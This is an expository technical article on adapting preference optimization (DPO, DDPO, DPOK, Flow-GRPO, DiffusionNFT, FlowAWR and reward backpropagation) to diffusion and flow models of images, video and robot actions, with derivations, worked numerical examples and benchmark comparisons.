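# Adapting preference optimization to diffusion models of images, video and robot actions

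## How diffusion models generate and what preference tuning asks of them

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an output, such as an image, through many small denoising steps. Most current image and video generators work this way, and so do many newer robot controllers. Preference tuning is a later stage of training, best known from language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. The standard methods rely on the probability of a given output, which a language model can compute with very little extra work. Computing it for a diffusion model takes a lot of computation, so researchers had to rework the methods.

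### From noise to an image

Training begins with real examples. Take an image x_0, stored as a long list of numbers, and mix it with Gaussian noise ε, in which every number is an independent draw from a bell curve. Time t runs from 0 for the clean image to 1 for pure noise, and the mixture at time t is

x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t ε, with a_t² + b_t² = 1.

A fixed schedule lowers a_t from 1 to almost 0. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), the first paper to show such models producing high-quality images, splits this forward process into 1,000 steps. With its settings, the original image has a weight of about 0.006 at the last step. The forward process has no trainable parts, and the formula gives the noisy sample at any t directly, so training doesn't have to simulate the steps in between.

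The network receives the noisy image, the time and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt c. It has to guess the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, times and noise draws:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²,

where θ stands for the network's weights. A correct guess of the noise is as good as a correct guess of the image, since subtracting the noise from x_t leaves a scaled copy of x_0.

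Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1, asks the network for its noise estimate, removes a small share of it, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until t = 0. Each step draws a slightly cleaner image x_s, with s just below t, from a Gaussian distribution:

p_θ(x_s | x_t, c) = N(μ_θ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² I).

The network's estimate sets the mean μ_θ, and the schedule sets the spread σ_t. Many text-to-image systems run this loop on a compressed version of the image to save computation, as Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*.

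The squared-error loss is a simplified version of a bound on the likelihood of the training data, with the bound's weights dropped. Before anyone tuned diffusion models on preferences, Ho and colleagues trained with both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. The true bound gave slightly better likelihoods but much worse images. Its FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, was 13.51, against 3.17 for the simplified loss.

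### Flow matching

A flow model drops the fresh noise and follows a deterministic path. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, and Liu and Gong (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, introduced the approach at about the same time. According to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, recent advanced image and video models use the straight-line version, which joins a data example x_0 to a noise sample x_1:

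x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1.

A point on this line moves at the constant velocity x_1 − x_0, and that velocity is the training target:

L = E ‖v_θ(x_t, c, t) − (x_1 − x_0)‖².

To generate an output, the sampler draws random noise x_1 and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until it reaches t = 0. The starting noise and the prompt determine the result.

Many training lines pass through the same point x_t, but the network can return only one velocity there, so it learns the average of their velocities. Lipman and colleagues proved that this averaged field carries the noise distribution to the data distribution. They also proved that regression on individual lines has the same gradient as regression on the averaged field, so the network can learn the field without anyone computing it directly, which is infeasible. The averaged paths can bend even though each training line is straight,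 so the sampler usually needs multiple steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image model that Liu and colleagues tune, takes 40 by default.

The two families are closely related. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *FlowCPO* that, under suitable choices of path, the noise estimate and the velocity field describe the same transport from noise to data. The only difference that matters much for tuning is whether the sampling steps are random.

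### Preference tuning in language models

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual recipe for language models, then proposes a shortcut. In the usual recipe, developers start with a model already fine-tuned on good examples. The model generates two answers to a prompt c, and a person picks the better one. The choice is recorded as the prompt, the preferred output x_w and the rejected output x_l.

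A choice between two answers is not yet a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, makes the connection. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of preferring one output over another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(x_w preferred to x_l | c) = σ(r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these predictions. The model also treats all disagreement between raters as noise around one shared scale, which is a considerable simplification for matters of taste.

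Developers then fit a reward model r_φ, usually a copy of the language model with a single number as its output, by minimizing −log σ(r_φ(c, x_w) − r_φ(c, x_l)) over the recorded choices. In the last stage they use reinforcement learning to solve

maximize E[r(c, x)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over the tuned model's own outputs, and β is the price of moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model among outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. The first matters because, as the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) warns, a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, and training can exploit its flaws. (Notation varies. Nahim,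 Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, give the penalty a weight of 1/β, so a large β in their formulas means a weak restraint.)

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(x | c) = π_ref(x | c) exp(r(c, x) / β) / Z(c).

Z(c) is a sum over all possible outputs that makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of π_opt gives β log Z(c) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the model, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π_θ equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum.

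The best model is therefore a reweighted version of the reference model. With β = 0.5, if one output scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e², or about 7.4, times what it was under the reference model. A smaller β increases this factor. Any output with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the best model, whatever its reward.

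Nobody can compute Z(c) for a language model, because it runs over every possible answer. The shortcut in direct preference optimization (DPO) is to solve the formula for the reward instead:

r(c, x) = β log [π_opt(x | c) / π_ref(x | c)] + β log Z(c).

Put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the two Z terms cancel. Replace π_opt with the trainable π_θ, ask for the highest probability of the recorded choices, and the loss is

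L_DPO = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(x_w | c) / π_ref(x_w | c)] − β log [π_θ(x_l | c) / π_ref(x_l | c)] ).

The loss removes the need for a separate reward model and for generating new answers during training. It replaces the reward model with an implicit reward, β log(π_θ / π_ref), which is high when the tuned model gives an output much higher probability than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues tested the loss on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it matched or beat reinforcement learning on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

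Training with this loss requires four log-likelihoods for each pair, two under the tuned model and two under the reference, plus the gradients of the first two. These are easy to compute for a language model, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that make it up), and one pass through the network gives all of them. Reinforcement learning also depends on likelihoods, since the usual policy gradient raises or lowers log π_θ(x | c) according to the reward. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) describes exact likelihoods as the central challenge in moving reinforcement learning from language models to diffusion models, and proposes one of the newer ways around it.

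### Why the likelihood is expensive

Each denoising step of the random sampler has a simple likelihood. The step is Gaussian, so its log-probability density is −‖x_s − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) plus a constant, which takes one pass through the network and simple arithmetic to compute. Adding these terms to the log-density of the starting noise gives the exact log-density of one complete path from noise to image.

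But many paths end at the same image, and its likelihood is the total over all of them:

p_θ(x_0 | c) = ∫ p(x_1) ∏ p_θ(x_s | x_t, c) d(all noisy images).

With 1,000 steps, this is an integral over 1,000 noisy images, each as large as the output. It has no closed form because μ_θ contains a neural network, so Ho and colleagues trained on a bound instead. Even the bound is slow to evaluate in full, taking hundreds to thousands of network passes for one output, according to Ai, He and colleagues (2025) in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*.

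Flow models offer an exact formula. Follow a small cloud of points from the data towards the noise. Where the cloud spreads out its density falls, and where it contracts the density rises. Keeping count of this gives, in the form used by Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026), in *StAD*,

log p_0(x_0) = log p_1(x_1) + ∫ div v_θ(x_t, c, t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

In this formula, x_1 is the noise that the flow reaches from x_0, and the divergence, div v_θ, is the rate at which the flow spreads out locally. An accurate integral typically takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, and Ai and colleagues report that ten or fewer give very inaccurate results. Each evaluation also requires the divergence, which is a sum of derivatives, one for each number in the output. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the exact calculation takes one backward pass through the network for each derivative. A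 colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, so each evaluation would need that many backward passes. Compressing the image reduces the number, but it remains large.

Hutchinson's estimator needs less computation. It probes the divergence in random directions and is correct on average. *Generative Models* calls the resulting noise negligible in practice, while Jagwani and colleagues thought it serious enough to build a method that reduces it. There is reason to take the noise seriously in DPO, because the loss applies a nonlinear function to a difference of log-likelihoods, so an estimate that is right on average still gives a loss that is wrong on average. Training must also backpropagate through the whole calculation for both outputs in each pair, thousands of times. Han and colleagues call the exact computation prohibitive during training.

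The likelihood can still be computed, and the amount of computation required is falling. Ai and colleagues trained a single network to predict both the output and the accumulated divergence in a few large steps, which cut the number of evaluations by two orders of magnitude. They demonstrated it on CIFAR-10 and on 64 by 64 pixel images, which are far smaller than those commercial generators produce.

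Most preference tuning methods work around this obstacle. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a separate decision and use its exact Gaussian likelihood. A deterministic flow has no such Gaussian, so Liu and colleagues first add randomness to the sampler. Other methods, which *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews, backpropagate the reward gradient through the sampler and need no likelihood. The diffusion version of DPO replaces the likelihoods with denoising errors, using a bound that *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) summarizes.

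### Images, videos and robot actions

Images, videos and robot actions have different judges. The most direct judge of images is a person who compares two made from the same prompt. Training needs far more judgments than people can give, so a learned scorer usually replaces the person. PickScore, the human-preference reward in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, was trained on a large collection of such comparisons and rates both visual quality and fit to the prompt. The aesthetic scorer that Black and colleagues use was trained on 176,000 ratings of single images on a scale from 1 to 10. The top-rated examples were mostly artworks, which suggests that the scorer favors images that look like art.

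Other rewards check a narrow fact about the image. When a prompt specifies a number of objects, Liu and colleagues run an object detector and deduct points in proportion to the miscount. When a prompt specifies the words on a sign, they compare the lettering in the image with those words, character by character. Black and colleagues also tried checking indirectly whether an image fits its prompt. A vision-language model describes the image, and the reward is the similarity between that description and the prompt.

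Raters and learned scorers judge videos too, but they have to assess movement and consistency over time as well as the look of each frame. A scorer built for still images can't measure movement or consistency.

In robotics the output is an action chunk, a short sequence of commands generated together from the robot's sensor readings. Nahim and colleagues illustrate the appeal of generative models with a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. A conventional controller that models actions with a single bell curve tends to average the two and steer for the middle. A diffusion model can keep both options, but it needs 5 to 100 network evaluations per action instead of one.

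Robot actions are usually judged by whether the task succeeds, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But the result often comes only after many action chunks, each of which changes the situation in which the next one starts, whereas an image generator is scored on one finished output. People can still have preferences about how a robot does a task. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) takes a policy trained on preference-free demonstrations and tunes it on a smaller set of new ones in which people show how they want the task done.

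Robot actions are also much smaller than images. A chunk of 16 commands for an arm with seven joints holds 112 numbers, while an image holds hundreds of thousands, so computing the exact divergence takes 112 backward passes at each point along the path. The likelihood still requires integrating over time, and Nahim and colleagues consider it substantially harder to evaluate for a flow policy than for a Gaussian one.

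## Policy gradients over the denoising steps

The simplest way to tune a diffusion model on a reward is reward-weighted regression. The model generates images, a scorer rates them, and the model trains on them with its ordinary loss, giving more weight to the better ones. This method treats a whole image as a single action. Policy gradient methods instead treat each denoising step as an action, so the likelihood of each action can be computed exactly. They have worked much better on images.

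### Reward-weighted regression

One way to approach π_opt, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, is to generate images with the reference model and fit the trainable model to them with weights based on exp(r/β):

maximize E[w(x_0) log π_θ(x_0 | c)], where w(x_0) = exp(r(c, x_0) / β) / Z(c).

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this gives π_opt exactly. Z(c) causes little trouble, because the average of exp(r/β) over the generated images estimates it. But log π_θ is the likelihood that diffusion models can't easily compute, so researchers put the denoising loss in its place:

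minimize E[w(x_0) ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²].

That loss is only a simplified bound, and the gap between the bound and the likelihood can vary between images, so lowering the weighted loss may not raise the weighted likelihood. Black and colleagues say the procedure therefore lacks a theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimizes the reward only very approximately. Robotics researchers use the same substitution. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) uses it in a baseline for flow policies, and notes that for flow models the loss is a bound only under some conditions.

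The weights are also never negative, so a bad image counts for less but doesn't push the model away from it. If developers repeat the procedure with fresh images from the latest model, the weights multiply. After k perfect rounds, the model's distribution would be proportional to π_ref exp(k r / β), which is the optimum for a weaker penalty, β/k instead of β. Nahim and colleagues warn that reward-weighted regression can end in a degenerate distribution with little variety.

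### Denoising as a series of decisions

In 2023 Black and colleagues proposed denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which recasts generation as a sequence of decisions. The state consists of the prompt, the time and the current noisy image. The action is the slightly cleaner image x_s, which the sampler draws from the Gaussian p_θ(x_s | x_t, c). The transition is deterministic, since the chosen image simply becomes part of the next state. The reward is r(c, x_0) after the last step and zero before it. (For a robot, this whole sequence yields one action chunk and sits inside a longer sequence of decisions about the task.)

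The integral over all paths now drops out, because the expected reward is an average over complete paths, and each path has an exact log-density. The starting noise doesn't depend on θ, so

∇ E[r(c, x_0)] = E[ r(c, x_0) Σ ∇ log p_θ(x_s | x_t, c) ],

with one term in the sum for each denoising step. The formula never asks how likely the final image was overall. It is enough to generate paths, score the images at the end and average.

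At each step, the sampler computes a mean μ_θ and adds noise σ_t ε, so the gradient of the log-density is the gradient of the mean multiplied by ε / σ_t. The update moves the mean in the direction the noise pushed the image if the reward is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Black and colleagues normalize the rewards for each prompt by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, so the update for a below-average image makes the steps that led to it less likely. Over many paths, the random pushes unrelated to the reward average out.

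This score-function gradient is valid only for paths from the current model, so each batch of images allows a single update. Generating images takes a lot of computation, and DDPO's second version reuses them by multiplying each term by the ratio

ρ = p_θ(x_s | x_t, c) / p_old(x_s | x_t, c),

where p_old is the model that generated the paths. The ratio corrects for the change in that step, but not for the change in how often the new model would reach x_t in the first place, so the estimate gets worse as the two models move apart. Clipping limits the damage. With A as the normalized reward, training maximizes

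min(ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A).

A denoising step stops contributing to the gradient once training has multiplied its probability by 1 + δ after a good image, or by 1 − δ after a bad one. Black and colleagues set δ to 0.0001, far below the values common in other reinforcement learning tasks.

Black and colleagues also had to deal with classifier-free guidance, which most text-to-image models need to produce good pictures. At every step, the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt, then extrapolates from the unprompted prediction past the prompted one. When they used reward-weighted regression and tuned only the prompted prediction, performance fell quickly after the first round. They suspected that the guidance strength no longer suited the changed network. Training on the guided prediction solved the problem.

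The main experiment tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 denoising steps and animal names as prompts, on three rewards for small JPEG files, large JPEG files and high aesthetic scores. For the same number of reward evaluations, both versions of DDPO beat reward-weighted regression on all three, and the version with the ratio did slightly better than the other. A difference in how often the methods refreshed their data confounded this comparison. DDPO generated 256 images per round, while the regression method generated 10,000 and trained on them for 400 updates. Black and colleagues therefore varied this frequency for the regression method. More frequent rounds improved its results up to a point and then worsened them, and it did not match DDPO at any setting. That makes the approximate likelihood the more probable cause of the gap, although positive-only weights could have contributed too.

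DDPO has no KL penalty. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed much the same policy gradient independently and added one. They wanted to penalize the divergence between the tuned and original distributions of final images, which again requires the unknown likelihoods, so they used an upper bound:

KL(final images) ≤ Σ E[ KL( p_θ(x_s | x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_s | x_t, c) ) ].

The bound holds because the divergence between two sets of paths is at least the divergence between their endpoints, and the divergence between paths is the sum of the divergences between steps. Each step is Gaussian with a fixed spread, so its divergence is ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²). The penalty can be stricter than intended because it also grows when the model takes a different path to the same image. To save computation, Fan and colleagues omit the gradient term that accounts for how early steps lead to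 states where later steps deviate more.

Fan and colleagues used their method, DPOK, to tune Stable Diffusion on ImageReward, a scorer trained on human ratings of images and their prompts. DPOK generally beat supervised tuning on both image quality and fit to the prompt. For a fairer comparison, they also gave the supervised version a KL penalty, which there amounts to adding a constant to every reward, so the training images count more equally. Black and colleagues later ran DDPO on the four DPOK prompts and scored higher on all of them, using a single model and no penalty. But they chose their own learning rate and took the DPOK scores from Fan and colleagues' paper, so the result is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

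### Restoring randomness to flow models

All of this assumes a random sampler. A deterministic flow step has no Gaussian density and adds no randomness for the update to reinforce or discourage. Liu and colleagues consider the lack of exploration the bigger problem, because samples vary only with the starting noise.

Their method, Flow-GRPO (2025), replaces the deterministic sampler with a random one that has the same marginals: at every time t the noisy images have the same distribution as before, although individual paths differ. The new sampler adds fresh noise and removes an equal amount of old noise to make room for it. A flow model can do this without retraining, because its velocity already contains an estimate of the noise. On a straight training line, the noise x_1 is exactly x_t + (1 − t)(x_1 − x_0). Put the predicted velocity v_θ into that expression to get the estimate n_θ = x_t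 + (1 − t) v_θ. A step of size h towards the clean image is then

x_{t−h} = x_t − [ v_θ + (σ_t² / 2t) n_θ ] h + σ_t √h ε.

When σ_t = 0, this is the ordinary deterministic step. Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a √(t / (1 − t)), which adds more noise early in generation, and found that a = 0.7 worked best for text rendering. At a = 0.1, the reward rose slowly because there was too little exploration. At values far above 0.7, the images were so degraded that training failed.

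The two samplers match exactly only when the steps are infinitely small. Suppose the noise estimate is perfect and the sampler takes a step of 0.1 from t = 0.5, with a = 0.7. The bracketed term lowers the weight of the old noise from 0.5 to 0.351, and the fresh noise adds an independent 0.221. Their combined standard deviation is 0.415, but on the straight line it would be 0.4. With a step of 0.025, the result is 0.4758 instead of 0.475. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that 40 random steps gave images that looked the same as the deterministic ones, while 10 gave blurred details and shifted colors.

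One method trains on images generated in 10 denoising steps, then returns to 40 deterministic steps when the model is in use. Cutting the denoising steps from 40 to 10 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward, but cutting them to 5 brought no consistent further gain.

The second half of the name stands for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language models. Instead of training another network to predict the average reward for a prompt, GRPO generates a group of outputs for it and compares them with each other. The advantage of output i is

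A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

For example, a prompt might ask for a sign that reads "RESTAURANT", with a reward of 1 minus the number of character edits needed to correct the lettering, divided by the length of the text. If four images need 6, 4, 1 and 1 edits, their rewards are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Subtracting the mean of 0.7 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.212 gives advantages of −1.41, −0.47, 0.94 and 0.94. Every denoising step on the path to an image gets that image's advantage. Rewards of 0.67, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.72 would give the same advantages, so a nearly tied group has as much influence as one with clear differences, which is a weakness when the rewards come from a noisy learned scorer.

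Flow-GRPO puts these advantages into the clipped objective and subtracts β times a KL penalty for each step. As in DPOK the steps are Gaussian, and the penalty has a closed form:

KL = (h/2) [ σ_t (1 − t) / (2t) + 1/σ_t ]² ‖v_θ − v_ref‖².

It needs only one extra pass through the frozen reference model.

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with groups of 24 images. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colors and positions, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. Counting accuracy rose from 50% to 95%, and relative position accuracy from 24% to 99%. Text rendering accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. Without the KL penalty, image quality or variety fell.

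GenEval's checks also supplied the training reward, so the 95% shows mainly that the optimization works. Other tests better measure what the model learned. Accuracy on 20 kinds of object absent from training rose from 64% to 90%. Accuracy on prompts for five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%, although the model had trained on prompts for two to four. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for positions in the image plane nearly doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for textures fell slightly.

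Liu and colleagues also compared update rules with the same group size. Flow-GRPO performed best, followed by an online form of DPO. Reward-weighted regression did much worse than Flow-GRPO and, as Black and colleagues had also found, didn't improve over time.

### Which steps deserve the credit

DanceGRPO, which appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO, uses the same kind of conversion. *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026) implements both in a common code base, where their sampling differs in the noise schedule, with σ_t held constant for DanceGRPO. MixGRPO, from later in 2025, makes only a few steps random and leaves the rest deterministic. Only the random steps need a policy gradient, so training takes less compute. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

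Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage, and many later methods try to improve on this. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, point out that early steps settle the layout and late ones the details. An early step can make a mistake, such as a wrong color, that later steps repair. If the final image scores well, Flow-GRPO reinforces the mistake along with the repair.

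One remedy is to estimate the finished image after every step, score the estimate, and credit the step with the change in score. The estimate can be computed in one step as x_t − t v_θ, but five short deterministic steps give a better one. The changes add up to the final score minus the score at the start, so rewarding them still rewards the final image. In the reported experiments, this method converged faster than Flow-GRPO and reached a higher reward. However, it requires a reward evaluation at every step and a scorer that works on half-formed images.

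Branching gets the same information by experiment. The sampler splits one path into several at a chosen step. The branches share everything before the split, so differences in their rewards must come from what happened afterwards. According to Liu, He and Li, one branching method, TreeGRPO, sped up training 2.4 times, and another, BranchGRPO, cut training time by 55% relative to DanceGRPO.

### Training on re-noised images

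Other methods use the ordinary training loss but are designed to avoid the faults of reward-weighted regression. They generate images with any sampler, score them, mix them with fresh noise as in pretraining, and train the model to predict the velocity from the noisy images. They don't use the sampler's intermediate steps.

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) uses bad images as negative examples. It rescales each reward to a value r between 0 and 1 and treats r as the probability that the image is good. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which adapts the method to generators that predict average velocities, explains the reasoning. The old model's output distribution, π_old, is a mixture of a good distribution proportional to r π_old and a bad one proportional to (1 − r) π_old. The old velocity is therefore an average of the good and bad velocities, so the direction from the old velocity to the good one is opposite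 to the direction from the old velocity to the bad one.

One network can then represent both. Write v_old for the frozen velocity of the model that generated the images and κ for a fixed number. (The papers call it β, but it is not a KL weight.) The two velocities are

v_good = v_old + κ (v_θ − v_old) and v_bad = v_old − κ (v_θ − v_old),

and the loss is

L = E[ r ‖v_good − u‖² + (1 − r) ‖v_bad − u‖² ],

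where u = x_1 − x_0 is the usual target for a generated image x_0 and fresh noise x_1. An image with r = 1 trains only the good velocity. An image with r = 0 trains only the bad one, and because v_bad is the mirror image of v_good, this pushes v_θ away from that image.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *FlowAWR*, rewrite the loss to show that each image pulls v_θ towards one of two targets, v_old + (u − v_old)/κ or v_old − (u − v_old)/κ. The reward decides how heavily each target counts, but never how far away it lies. They regard this as a weakness and derive the distance from the KL-penalized optimum. The velocity field that generates π_opt is

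v_opt = v_old + E[ A (u − v_old) ], with A = exp(r/β) / φ(x_t) − 1,

where the average runs over all images x_0 that could lie behind x_t, and φ(x_t) is the average of exp(r/β) over the same images. FlowAWR regresses v_θ on v_old + A (u − v_old), one image at a time. In practice φ is unknown, so Fu and colleagues replace it with the average of exp(r/β) over the group of images for that prompt, and set β to the standard deviation of the rewards in the current batch.

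With the four signs from before and a β of 0.212, the coefficients A are −0.84, −0.58, 0.71 and 0.71. Each coefficient is the normalized weight from reward-weighted regression multiplied by the group size, minus one. The subtraction matters because it turns the two worst images into examples to avoid.

Although DiffusionNFT uses two fixed targets, its pull also grows with the reward, as FlowAWR's does. Averaged over the images that could have produced a given x_t, its loss is lowest at v_old + (2/κ) E[r (u − v_old)], so the pull grows linearly, whereas FlowAWR's grows exponentially. For small differences in reward, the two agree if κ = 2β.

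### Cost, bias and sampler mismatch

The regression methods need far fewer training steps. In direct comparisons on single rewards, *DiffusionNFT* was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. It also doesn't need classifier-free guidance, so generating an image takes half as many network passes, and it doesn't have to store the noisy images along each path. Fu and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are more complete because they also include each model's scores on the tests it was not trained for.

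| Training reward | Method | Training steps | GenEval | Text | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with guidance | – | – | 0.63 | 0.59 | 21.75 |
| None, without guidance | – | – | 0.24 | 0.12 | 19.90 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | over 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 21.67 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 20.19 |
| GenEval | FlowAWR | 500 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 20.25 |
| Text | Flow-GRPO | 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 21.80 |
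| Text | DiffusionNFT | 400 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 19.15 |
| Text | FlowAWR | 260 | 0.29 | 0.975 | 19.43 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.33 |
| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 23.82 |
| PickScore | FlowAWR | 1,200 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 24.12 |

(The abstract of *FlowAWR* gives Flow-GRPO a PickScore of 23.50, which is its score on a different set of prompts.)

On PickScore the newer methods reach a better result sooner, with little or no extra loss on other measures. On the two narrow rewards they reach the target very quickly, but the resulting models are much worse than Flow-GRPO's at everything else. Tuning caused only part of that gap. The regression methods start from the model without guidance, which is poor at everything, and training on a narrow reward improves only the skill that reward measures. So the large speed ratios are between models that aren't equally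 good.

Training on several rewards in sequence removes most of this problem. DiffusionNFT then scored 0.93, 0.90 and 23.36 on the three tests after 1,700 steps, and FlowAWR scored 0.93, 0.91 and 23.60 after 1,500. FlowAWR was two to five times as fast on single rewards, but here it needed only about 12% fewer steps. Differences of that size are hard to interpret across code bases, because speed also depends on implementation. In Ping and colleagues' framework, caching the text encodings made a training step 1.74 times as fast without changing the algorithm. Ping and colleagues also ran Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and a related method on another image model, FLUX.1-dev, and all three matched the reward gains of their original implementations.

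None of the methods follows the exact gradient of its objective. The plain score-function gradient is unbiased for the random sampler, but the practical versions reuse old paths, clip the ratio ρ and divide by a group's standard deviation. Clipping also affects ratios above and below one unevenly. On paths from the old model, the average of log ρ is minus the KL divergence between the two models, so it is negative when the models differ, and the ratio is typically below one. Ping and colleagues include a variant, GRPO-Guard, that reweights the time steps to counter this imbalance.

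Advantage weighted matching, the third method in their comparison, multiplies the ordinary flow-matching loss by the advantage. *NormGuard* (2026) explains that the method replaces the likelihood with the same kind of lower bound as reward-weighted regression. This bound guarantees even less when the advantage is negative. Raising it for a good image at least raises the minimum possible likelihood, but lowering it for a bad image doesn't force the likelihood down.

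DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR avoid likelihoods, but FlowAWR's proof that its loss leads to v_opt applies only to the exact coefficient A, in which φ depends on x_t. Near the end of generation, the noisy image nearly determines the finished one, and the exact A shrinks towards zero. The experiments replace φ with a group average that ignores x_t, so their coefficient does not shrink. The derivation also requires v_old to be the true average velocity for the images it generates, which pretraining encourages but tuning may disturb. FlowAWR measures its KL penalty from a slowly updated copy of the model in training. This limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still move the model far from the original.

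Regression on finished images lets developers train on outputs from the same deterministic sampler that users will run, whereas Flow-GRPO trains with a different sampler from the one it deploys. Savani and colleagues argue that noise in Flow-GRPO's training images also weakens the reward signal, because scorers were trained on clean images. They propose a random sampler that produces cleaner images. Liu and colleagues think the noise does little harm, since GRPO only needs to rank the images within a group.

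Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the mismatch between random and deterministic samplers in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*. Before tuning, the two samplers produce the same distribution of outputs because the network's noise estimate matches the distribution it generates. Tuning on the final reward alone doesn't preserve that match at intermediate times, so the samplers' output distributions can differ afterward. They prove that the resulting gap in expected reward is at most a constant times the larger of η and η², where η is the noise level relative to the standard diffusion sampler. The constant depends on how smooth the network and the reward are, so the bound alone doesn't give a numerical limit for a real image model.

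In their experiments, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on ImageReward for 200 steps at η = 1.2. The score of deterministic samples rose from 0.32 to 0.92, and that of random samples reached 1.03. More noise in training improved deterministic samples only up to a point. They scored 0.84 at η = 1, 0.92 at η = 1.2 and 0.77 at η = 1.5. With MixGRPO on FLUX.1, the gap between random and deterministic samples shrank towards zero.

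In a longer run with PickScore as the training reward, the mismatch shrank on ImageReward, where the gap fell from 0.160 before training to 0.020 after 1,400 steps. Sheng and colleagues say the gaps narrowed consistently, but the PickScore gap varied between 0.09 and 0.18 with no clear trend. At step 1,476 the reward collapsed, and the PickScore gap jumped to 0.907.

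## Sending the reward's gradient back through the sampler

Scorers such as PickScore and ImageReward are neural networks, so backpropagation can compute how the score would change if any pixel value changed slightly. The sampler is also a chain of network passes, so training can backpropagate through it to the generator's weights. Unlike policy gradient methods, which use only each image's score, this approach requires no likelihoods and usually learns much faster. But it needs more memory and a differentiable reward, and the gradient can grow out of control over many steps.

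### The chain rule through every step

Write a denoising step as x_s = f_θ(x_t, c, t), with s just below t. Backpropagation starts at the finished image with g_0 = ∇r(x_0), which has one derivative for each number in the image, and moves towards the noise:

g_t = (∂x_s/∂x_t)ᵀ g_s.

The vector g_s measures how the final reward responds to a small change in x_s. Combining it with the response of x_s to the weights gives one step's share of the gradient, and the shares add up:

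∇_θ r = Σ (∂f_θ(x_t, c, t)/∂θ)ᵀ g_s.

Because the reward is a single number, each step takes only one backward pass. A random sampler also works if its noise draws are treated as constants.

A simple case shows why this learns faster than a policy gradient. Suppose a single Gaussian step produces d numbers, the reward is linear in them, and we want its gradient with respect to the step's mean. Differentiating the reward gives that gradient exactly from one sample. A policy gradient estimate from one sample, even with the average reward subtracted, has an expected squared error of d + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient. Stable Diffusion's compressed images contain 16,384 numbers, so the policy gradient would need about 16,000 samples to bring its error down to the size of the gradient itself. Real rewards aren't linear and their gradients vary from image to image, so the advantage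 is smaller in practice.

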